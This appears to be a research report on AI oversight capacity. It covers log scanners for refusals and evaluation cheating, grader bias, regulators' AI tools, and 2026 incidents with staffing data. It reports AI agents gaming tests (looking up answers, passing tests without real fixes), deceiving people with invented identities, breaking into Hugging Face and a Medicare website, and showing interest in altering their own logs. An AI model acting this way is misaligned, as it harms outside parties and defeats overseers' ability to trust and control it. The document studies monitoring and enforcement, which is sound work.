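AISI, its American counterpart, METR and several other organizations have since agreed on a method. A scanner is any program that searches logs for a pattern, from a simple word search to a language model with detailed instructions. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, demonstrate the method by building a scanner for refusals:

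1. **Define the purpose.** Models had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They put the logs in a searchable database and removed incomplete runs.
3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring logs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other words.
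4. **Refine the question.** They asked whether refusals explained the failures, and listed what direct and indirect refusals look like.
5. **Write the scanner.** A language model received each log with definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal. It had to explain its choice and cite the relevant messages.
6. **Validate it.** A researcher labeled 400 logs and compared the labels with the scanner's.
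7. **Use the results.** The researchers could then count refusals for each model or run the refused tasks again.

The scanner's F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall, and is close to 1 only if both are high. When choosing among all four categories, the scanner agreed with the researcher 99.0% of the time, or on all but about four of 400 logs. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner but then report results for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced these scores.

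These scores are excellent, but refusals are among the easier things to recognize, and a single researcher provided all the labels. The validation also showed that the definitions did not clearly cover agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, which the researchers decided to count as an indirect refusal. They then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. An office that revises a scanner this way should finish by testing it on new logs, because a scanner adjusted to fit one set of labels will score higher on that set than on others.

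Most of this work is labor, and the scanner does the largest part of it. The researchers had to decide only once that giving up counts as refusing.

Scanners also sometimes start solving the task in the log instead of grading it, or report something that isn't there. Requiring them to cite messages reduces false reports and lets a person check each report quickly. Scanners are less accurate on longer logs, though nobody has measured well how fast their accuracy falls. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which follows the same guide, tried three models as the scanner and reports that the choice "proved consequential". An office that upgrades its model therefore has to validate the scanner again.

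### Cheating on evaluations

The US center, still called CAISI in December 2025, used a scanner to look for cheating in logs from its past evaluations. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff started with scanners that flagged too much, such as every internet search, because they could remove false alarms later but might never learn of missed cases. People reviewed the hits, used their findings to improve the scanners' instructions, and saved their decisions for later checks.

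Several models reviewed each log, and their disagreements showed where the rules were unclear. False alarms fell substantially when the models also received the intended solution to each task. The table shows the successful cheating that CAISI found.

| Test | What the agent did | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Looked up the solution online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the software that contained the fix | o3: 2 |
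| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without properly fixing the problem | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Caused the required damage without using the intended flaw | Several tasks, at least five models |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server freeze. Instead, it sent the server random data until the server stopped responding.

People confirmed every case in the table, so false alarms are unlikely, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others. The logs came from different sets of models and different numbers of attempts, so the counts are a poor guide to which model cheats most. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, and none succeeded.

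CAISI was partly responsible for some of the cheating. It had not told models that looking up Cybench solutions online was forbidden, and in another test it had banned research that a human expert would normally do. CAISI rewrote these rules, which also reduced the scanner's false alarms. It took its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites.

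A scanner can reveal a flaw in a test only if an agent has run into it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of a test that may accept an answer that lists every possibility. If no agent tries this, the logs contain no sign of the problem, and someone has to find it by inspecting the test.

In July 2026, AISI published rates of attempted cheating, successful or not, in its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model labeled whole logs and individual actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases it missed, they tested it on cases that people had found.

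The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI treats these rates as minimums, but its post does not give the estimated share of cases that the monitor missed. That share could change the ranking. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts and 50% of Mythos Preview's, both models would have cheated in about 16% of runs. A model that hides its cheating better would look more honest, so an office needs each model's miss rate before it compares them.

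Evaluators need to read what the models did, not just ask them about it. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorized action in 40% of its cases.

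### What a clean scan proves

Serious misbehavior is rare, which affects how much work a scanner saves and how much an office can conclude from the scanner's results. Suppose an office has 10,000 logs and 20 of them contain a dangerous action. Its scanner catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless logs. Staff have about 216 logs to review, of which 200 are false alarms. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 72 hours, while reading all 10,000 logs would take more than 3,300.

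That greatly reduces how much staff must read, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false. But four of the 9,784 logs that the scanner passed are dangerous. If staff read a random 300 of the passed logs, they have an 88% chance of finding none of the four. Even then, they could conclude only that probably fewer than 1% of the passed logs are dangerous, which could still mean almost 100 logs.

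Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a scanner's settings according to its purpose. If an office is looking for a few dangerous incidents, the scanner should miss as few as possible, because people can easily dismiss false alarms. An office that wants to compare how often two models misbehave has to control both misses and false alarms. It can estimate the misses by planting known cases among the logs, as it would plant errors to test human reviewers, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones.

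### Measuring a grader's bias

A simple agreement score does not show why a model grader and a person disagree. The grader might be inconsistent, or it might reliably favor long answers or answers from related models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's method for separating these explanations by estimating the grader's biases and the tested models' quality at the same time.

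The method is a form of regression, a statistical technique that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form, the score depends on

β0 + β1 × grader + β2 × model + β3 × (grader × model) + β4 × length

Here β1 measures whether the grader is more generous than a person, and β2 compares the models that wrote the answers. The term β3 measures favoritism, the extra credit a particular grader gives a particular model, and β4 measures whether longer answers get higher scores.

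Suppose a person gives models A and B an average of 6 out of 10 each, while the model grader gives A 7.5 and B 6.5. The grader scores one point higher than the person on average. An office could correct for this by subtracting a point from every score, but A would still be one point ahead of B. If A also writes longer answers, that gap might reflect a bias toward long answers rather than toward A. The method can separate the two biases if each model has written both long and short answers.

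The sum in the formula is a position on a hidden, continuous scale. This is because scores from 1 to 10 are ordered categories, and the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. The method also estimates the boundaries between scores. Because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each bias and how probable they are. With 100 graded answers, the range may be too wide to tell whether a grader is biased, and the office then knows it needs more human scores.

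The demonstrations use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased real graders are. The later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adds a way to estimate how closely two graders would agree if their systematic biases were removed. That would help an office decide whether to correct a grader's scores or replace the grader. But the method measures differences between graders, so it cannot show that the human grader was right.

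### Shopping agents and simulated customers

British regulators outside AI safety have used language models to monitor businesses. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four of these regulators, reviewed their work in June 2026. DRCF (2026) describes AI agents that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) built to go through online purchases as a customer would and record each step. The agents look for practices such as drip pricing, in which a shop advertises a low price and adds mandatory charges during checkout. This work has led the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others.

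Drip pricing suits this approach because the evidence is on a public website. An agent can record the first price and the last, and a person can confirm the difference in a minute. For frontier AI, an agent could similarly check whether developers have published the documents the law requires, or whether a public chatbot still answers a dangerous question. With access only to the public internet, it could not see how a company uses an unreleased model.

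The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a short pilot on detecting "sludge", meaning obstacles that make it hard to do things like cancel a subscription. Staff normally look for sludge by clicking through websites. In the pilot, language models played different kinds of customers and completed many audits quickly, but they needed careful instructions to give consistent results and sometimes misread web pages. The FCA concluded that people still had to check the findings. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) gives no error rates, so it's hard to tell whether the checking used up much of the time saved.

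Several of the regulators also test their tools on questions with reference answers before wider use. They report that preparing the answers takes a long time, and that the tests work best when the requirements are easy to state. A tool that looks for late reports would therefore be easier to test than one that looks for weak safety arguments.

The CMA's eight investigations are evidence that its agents find things worth pursuing, but there is no baseline to compare them with. The CMA might have opened some of the cases anyway after customers complained. The account, which the regulators wrote themselves, also omits how many websites the agents visited and how many false alarms they raised. To measure the benefit, the CMA could randomly assign 200 similar retailers to its agents or its usual methods and compare confirmed breaches per hour of staff time. This trial wouldn't show whether the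 saved hours lead to more finished cases.

Nobody counts the violations that a tool misses, but an office can estimate them by having both AI agents and people search the same websites. Suppose the agents find 30 violations, the people find 20, and 15 are on both lists. The people found half of the agents' 30, so their 20 are probably about half of all the violations, and the total is roughly 40. The two searches found 35 different violations, so both missed about five. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If a well-disguised charge fools both the agents and the people, the true number is higher.

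### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further in giving its whole staff a language model, Elsa, which mainly helps them work with documents. When the FDA introduced it in 2025, RAPS, a professional society for health regulation, reported the agency's claim that Elsa can't hallucinate. In July of that year, press reports described Elsa inventing studies and misrepresenting research, and some FDA reviewers called it clunky.

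In the same RAPS article, FDA official Walsh called connecting the agency's models to the internet "a big security risk". In May 2026 the agency launched Elsa 4.0, which can search the web, according to Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* (2026). Staff can also use it to build their own agents, draft documents and analyze data. Elsa's underlying model has changed from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, so tests of the early versions are weak evidence of how the current one performs.

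The larger change may be in Elsa's access to data. FDA combined more than 40 data sources and systems into a platform called HALO and began connecting Elsa to it, so that staff no longer have to upload documents to each conversation. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes this as a move from reviewers bringing data to the tool to a tool that "sits on top of" the agency's data. Elsa could now find a relevant file that a reviewer did not know existed, but a reviewer who did not choose the files will find it harder to notice that one is missing.

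The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that Elsa frees staff from tedious work and makes them more efficient. That may well be true of summaries and searches, but neither his statement nor the early reports that it invented studies measure how often the tool is right. An oversight body that wants a similar tool would learn more if the FDA published Elsa's error rates on past applications.

### New kinds of behavior

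Scanners have mostly been shown to work on behavior that somebody had already described. In an incident at AISI in July 2026, agents did something new. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that AISI ran 122 times with several models, with open internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

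AISI's general security monitoring, rather than a scanner built for the test, raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. They then found the full set of actions by going through all 122 runs with scanners and expert reading. Scanning was therefore useful once a much cruder signal had prompted the search and staff knew roughly what to look for.

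A monitor that compared the agents' actions with the task's written rules might not have caught the false identities either. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and checking past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed.

Evaluators can catch behavior nobody has anticipated by describing what should happen and flagging everything else. CAISI did this when it asked its scanner to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one. This method requires an intended solution, which does not exist for an agent that spends a week on ordinary work inside a company. Most of that agent's harmless actions would also be unexpected, so the method would flag them too.

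An office can measure part of this weakness with its old logs. It could remove every mention of one type of cheating, such as looking up solutions online, from a scanner's instructions and see whether the scanner still flags it. If the scanner finds 90% of familiar cheating but only 40% of the type left out, staff should expect it to miss much of the next model's new kinds of cheating. The test covers only types that people have already discovered, and the scanner would probably catch less than 40% of stranger ones.

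### The case for automated supervision

AISI could stop its agents within an hour because it was running them, but a regulator usually learns much later what a company's agents did. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that retrospective oversight no longer works for managing risk when agents act on their own, and that regulation has to become active instead of reactive.

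They argue that AI agents weaken the assumption behind most regulation that a company's staff can foresee and control the risks of its activities. A person gives an agent a goal, but the agent chooses the means and may change them as it works. The company using the agent often did not build it and may not know about weaknesses that the developer knows. The company also cannot rely on the agent's explanation of what it did.

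The Mills Review, a 2026 review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, identified a similar problem. As Reed and colleagues quote it, handing decisions to agents may leave the regulator unable to identify who is responsible for the outcomes. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the agent primarily responsible but assign some responsibility to developers and others in the supply chain. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many such companies, funded their research.

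Automated supervision would be one way to make oversight active. Software would scan records of agents' actions as they arrive, and alert an official or stop an action that breaks a fixed limit. The main argument for it is speed, since an agent can contact a stranger, send a file and create another account within minutes, while an information request may take weeks. No office could hire enough people to read such records live.

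Retrospective review is too slow to prevent the incident it examines, but it can still prevent later ones. AISI's retrospective search established what its agents had done, and an office needs the same kind of evidence to fine a company or change a rule.

False alarms are a serious practical objection. If a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of them, officials receive 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy about 21 people full time. The office could raise the alert threshold, but it would then miss more real incidents. It could also let another model dismiss most alerts, which helps only if that model doesn't share the scanner's blind spots.

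A permanent feed of company logs would contain trade secrets and customers' private data, which would add to the danger from hackers that Wills describes. In Europe, the feed would probably need a new legal basis, because Article 91 covers only specific requests. A company whose agents caused harm might also argue that the regulator had watched them and raised no objection.

These objections are weaker if the developer runs the monitoring and the oversight body tests it. Officials could plant a harmless imitation of an incident in the developer's systems, without telling the staff who watch the alerts, and measure how long the staff take to notice it and stop the agent. Such drills would require far less data and give officials a miss rate they can compare between companies. They would also require legal authority, people who can invent a convincing incident, and some way to stop the developer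 from tuning its monitor to the previous drill.

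## Case reports of frontier AI oversight in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems several times, and public bodies had to respond. Four cases have enough of a public record to show who did the work and what delayed it. They are the European Commission's first information requests, an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, AISI's own test incident, and a breach of an Australian health website.

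### The Commission's first information requests

The AI Office began using its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked AI developers to detail their safety practices, as Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

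Accounts of the number of companies also differ. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the clearest figures, reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. These figures roughly fit the total of more than 30 that the Commission had confirmed, according to the agency report in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, perhaps mistaking the overall total for the copyright figure.

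In the safety requests, the Commission asked the companies what protections they had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. It also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. By 9 November, 11 weeks after the requests, the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analyzing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

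On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions, asking how many incidents their agents had caused, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

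*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. But in November Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible next step, so Euronews may have been referring to the information requests. On 16 November the office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Coverage up to early December was still mainly about the questions.

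The public accounts omit how many officials are reviewing the replies, when the replies arrived, and whether the officials use AI tools. Reading time alone probably doesn't explain the 11 weeks. If each of ten companies sent 500 pages and a reviewer read 20 pages an hour, four reviewers would finish in less than two weeks. Virkkunen said that evaluating advanced models takes talent, expertise and enough time, which suggests that both judgment and labor are scarce.

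The November questions suggest that officials also lacked information. However carefully they read the safety replies, they could not count incidents that the companies had not reported or had not yet found. The office might have received a count sooner if it had asked for one in August, since the attack on Hugging Face was public by then. Nobody has explained why it asked about general practices first. Choosing which question to ask takes up little of the working time, but a poor choice can delay the answer by months.

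The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Doing its own tests should make it less dependent on written replies and, if Cohen and Levinthal are right, help its staff understand those replies better.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

From 8 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

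On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR published it 28 days after the agreement.

The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 logs, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many logs ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the logs averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, which is about 70 years of full-time work.

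The investigators gave most of the log reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed others. The team used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per log. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents sorted messages, searched every log for particular behavior and picked out passages for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators had to check.

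Some of the checks were simple. The investigators tested whether relevant logs were missing by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their logs accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many individual logs had small gaps.

The analysis itself was harder to check. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it summarized a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The results also depended on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. A narrow search found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering their own logs, while earlier, looser searches gave about 50%.

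METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. But they believed the scoring software would also check how they got those answers, so they looked for records of other runs that might reveal how it worked. OpenAI had not included such a check.

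The agents' written reasoning and the order of events both support this account. The agents had the answers more than two days before the main attack began, so stealing answer keys would have gained them little. Still, agents may have had different motives, and their written reasoning may not fully explain their actions. The investigators were more confident about how many agents took part than about individual episodes, some of which they knew mainly from summaries by the analysis agents.

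The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, though they noticed no specific lies. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its logs.

Better access improved the investigation too. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 logs that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got the much larger set on the third visit, and only then learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

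OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards and how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment. It reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

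AI tools largely removed the labor limit in this case, leaving the investigators' judgment as the main limit. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes. But no team could have read the logs in a month, so the realistic alternative was to study a small sample.

### The UK institute's own test incident

Agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI did not need anyone's permission to investigate, and it had the logs, the experts and control of the machines.

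The institute's security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within the hour. Later that day, the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

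Scanners and experts took "hours and days" to review all 122 runs. AISI does not say how many people or hours this took. Its figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol included unauthorized actions. These runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take unauthorized actions elsewhere.

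AISI had no monitor watching the test, and the behavior went unnoticed for three days. A shortage of people to read the logs does not explain the delay, because a language model could have read the logs of the 122 runs as the agents produced them. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

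This looks partly like a failure of absorptive capacity. By February, AISI's measurements had shown models' hacking abilities growing much faster than it had estimated three months earlier, yet the rules for this test stayed the same. The connection is easier to see in hindsight. AISI had never seen agents target real people with deception in this way, so even an evaluator who knew the measurements well might not have expected it.

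Besides introducing live monitoring, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. Another change is to check that the intended solution to each task works. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently.

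Most of these changes need engineering work more than rare expertise. The hard part may be knowing when to reconsider them. An institute could set a review date in advance, or require a review whenever a new model scores much higher than the last one. The review would then not depend on someone noticing that an old decision has become dangerous.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until almost three months later. It described the impact as minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

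Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
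| From the email to taking the website offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From then to informing the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

The government received no notice until 83 of the 92 days had passed. More analysts or better software at Australia's AI Safety Institute would not have shortened that delay, because the institute had nothing to analyze. Services Australia could in principle have found the intrusion in its own website's records. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

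OpenAI needed a great deal of computing to find such incidents. By the time of Kwon's testimony, it was using its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. METR's investigators used less than that daily amount in their six days on site. No outside body could have searched the same data without OpenAI's cooperation.

OpenAI controlled the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributes them to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the inquiry that giving notice with partial information would have been better. A law that required notice within three days of discovery would have saved up to 26 days, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

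The government also lost time after the email arrived. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, and staff at Services Australia first saw the message nearly 36 hours later, in a daily check on a Friday afternoon. They began to confirm the flaw on Monday. Software that sorted the inbox could have flagged an email from OpenAI within minutes, and a weekend team could have started before Monday. The timeline mentions no AI tools on the government's side.

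The delay in informing the AI Safety Institute had more to do with organization. On 19 September a representative of the responsible minister asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, and its security chief replied that it had not. His staff had focused on confirming and fixing the flaw, which they had rated as low impact. That was sensible for an ordinary security flaw, but it left out the institute, whose staff were best placed to ask why an AI agent had broken in.

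A few days can matter for a more serious flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including reporting deadlines for AI incidents. It plans a new regulator that can evaluate models itself. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, which may encourage them to report before they have all the facts.

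### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessments in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies instead of testing finished models from a distance. Anthropic committed to the idea unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

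METR's six days at OpenAI give an idea of what such evaluators could do. When the investigators found gaps in their logs, they could ask the people who had collected the logs, and OpenAI provided a far larger set within about two weeks. The Commission, by contrast, followed up more than ten weeks after its first questions. An evaluator already inside could presumably start on the day of an incident, without first negotiating access.

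Embedding evaluators would therefore mainly address the lack of access, but how much it helps depends on the terms. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyze their training data, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Without access to the models and training data, an evaluator may be able to describe what the agents did but not find out why they learned to do it.

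Evaluators' judgment could improve over time. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Someone who works through many such cases, and later learns which early suspicions were right, gets the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for reliable intuition. New evaluators lack this experience. Embedding three experienced people at each of ten developers would take 30 full-time staff, probably from the same small group that public offices are trying to hire from, and could leave those offices with less expertise.

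A public office would also gain little from evaluators who could not tell it what they found. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach by 12 August, but could have warned Australia only if the contract allowed it. A right to report serious incidents to the affected government without the company's approval would matter more here than a larger team. The office would still need someone to receive and act on the warning.

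Evaluators who depend on a company for access, computing credit and future invitations may soften their criticism, much as Wills fears that supervisors will become too deferential. METR's openness about this pressure makes its report more credible but does not remove the pressure. A public body could pay the evaluators, rotate them between companies and fix their access in advance, so a company could not end an assessment because it disliked the findings.

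### How far the cases can be generalized

METR's investigation shows that three people with AI agents can produce a detailed account of more than a thousand very long logs in under a month. Nobody has checked this account against a full human reading, so the case does not show how accurate such accounts usually are. The Medicare breach shows that a government can fail to notice an AI agent's intrusion for 12 weeks, but not how often this happens.

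The four cases are also an unusual selection. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, but the detailed Australian timeline is public because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents. Other organizations may have acted on OpenAI's warnings within an hour or ignored them. Oversight that prevents an incident is also less likely to make the news. All four cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about developers that look for incidents less carefully or report fewer of them.

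Even within a single case, identifying the main limit takes some guesswork. No one tested whether the AI Office would have finished sooner with more reviewers, or reran the AISI test with a monitor in place. The Medicare case is the clearest because its dates show how long each stage took. OpenAI and the organizations it notified could publish the same four dates for every incident: when it happened, when the company found it, when it gave notice, and when the recipient acted. With a hundred such records, an oversight body could see whether the Australian delays were typical and which stage usually takes longest.

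## Staffing and backlog records as evidence of absorptive capacity

An oversight body could measure its absorptive capacity by recording what it did with each finding it received. Public records of this kind are scarce, but more is known about how many people the main offices employ and what happened elsewhere when findings arrived faster than anyone could deal with them.

### Staff, money and empty posts

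A Commission official gave Soares (2026) the figures for the AI Office reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Other official counts differ a little. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The figure on the Commission's own page was "more than 125".

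| Office | Staff | Specialists | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) |
| UK institute | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
| US center | 184 proposed | No official count found | About $10 million in 2026 |

The AI Office took about two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission planned for a staff of 140 and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why recruitment was slow. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can also employ only EU citizens, whereas the UK institute accepts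 nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

The Commission wants 38 more posts for enforcement. Soares explains that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) reported them as an expansion already under way. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so the new posts could roughly double the staff. The total would still be far below the 150 or more people likely to be needed, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

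The figure of 250 for the UK institute comes from the institute itself, as reported by Transformer. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gave roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which may count only technical staff. The annual budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government added £120 million in October 2026. That is almost two years' spending at the current rate.

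The UK institute's budget is about $88 million a year at the exchange rate The Indian Express used, nearly nine times the US center's. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the US center at least $84 million a year, about as much as the UK institute gets, and has recommended a staff of 184. The center also had no permanent leader when AP reported on it in the autumn.

### What headcount leaves out

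The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole office, ran the unit in the meantime. Applications for the post of Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce an appointment until August 2026, when it named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. A count of the office's staff would not have shown that throughout 2025 it lacked two of the people best placed to turn technical results into decisions.

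The staff's mix of knowledge also matters. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. That should help them understand a report about escaped AI agents, but probably not one about virology. The unit's new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. He may still be a good choice, since a unit of specialists also needs someone who knows how to get a decision through the Commission.

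IFP considers the US center's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the center to have direct access to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. A team of 184 could produce twice as many sound findings, but they might have no effect without that access.

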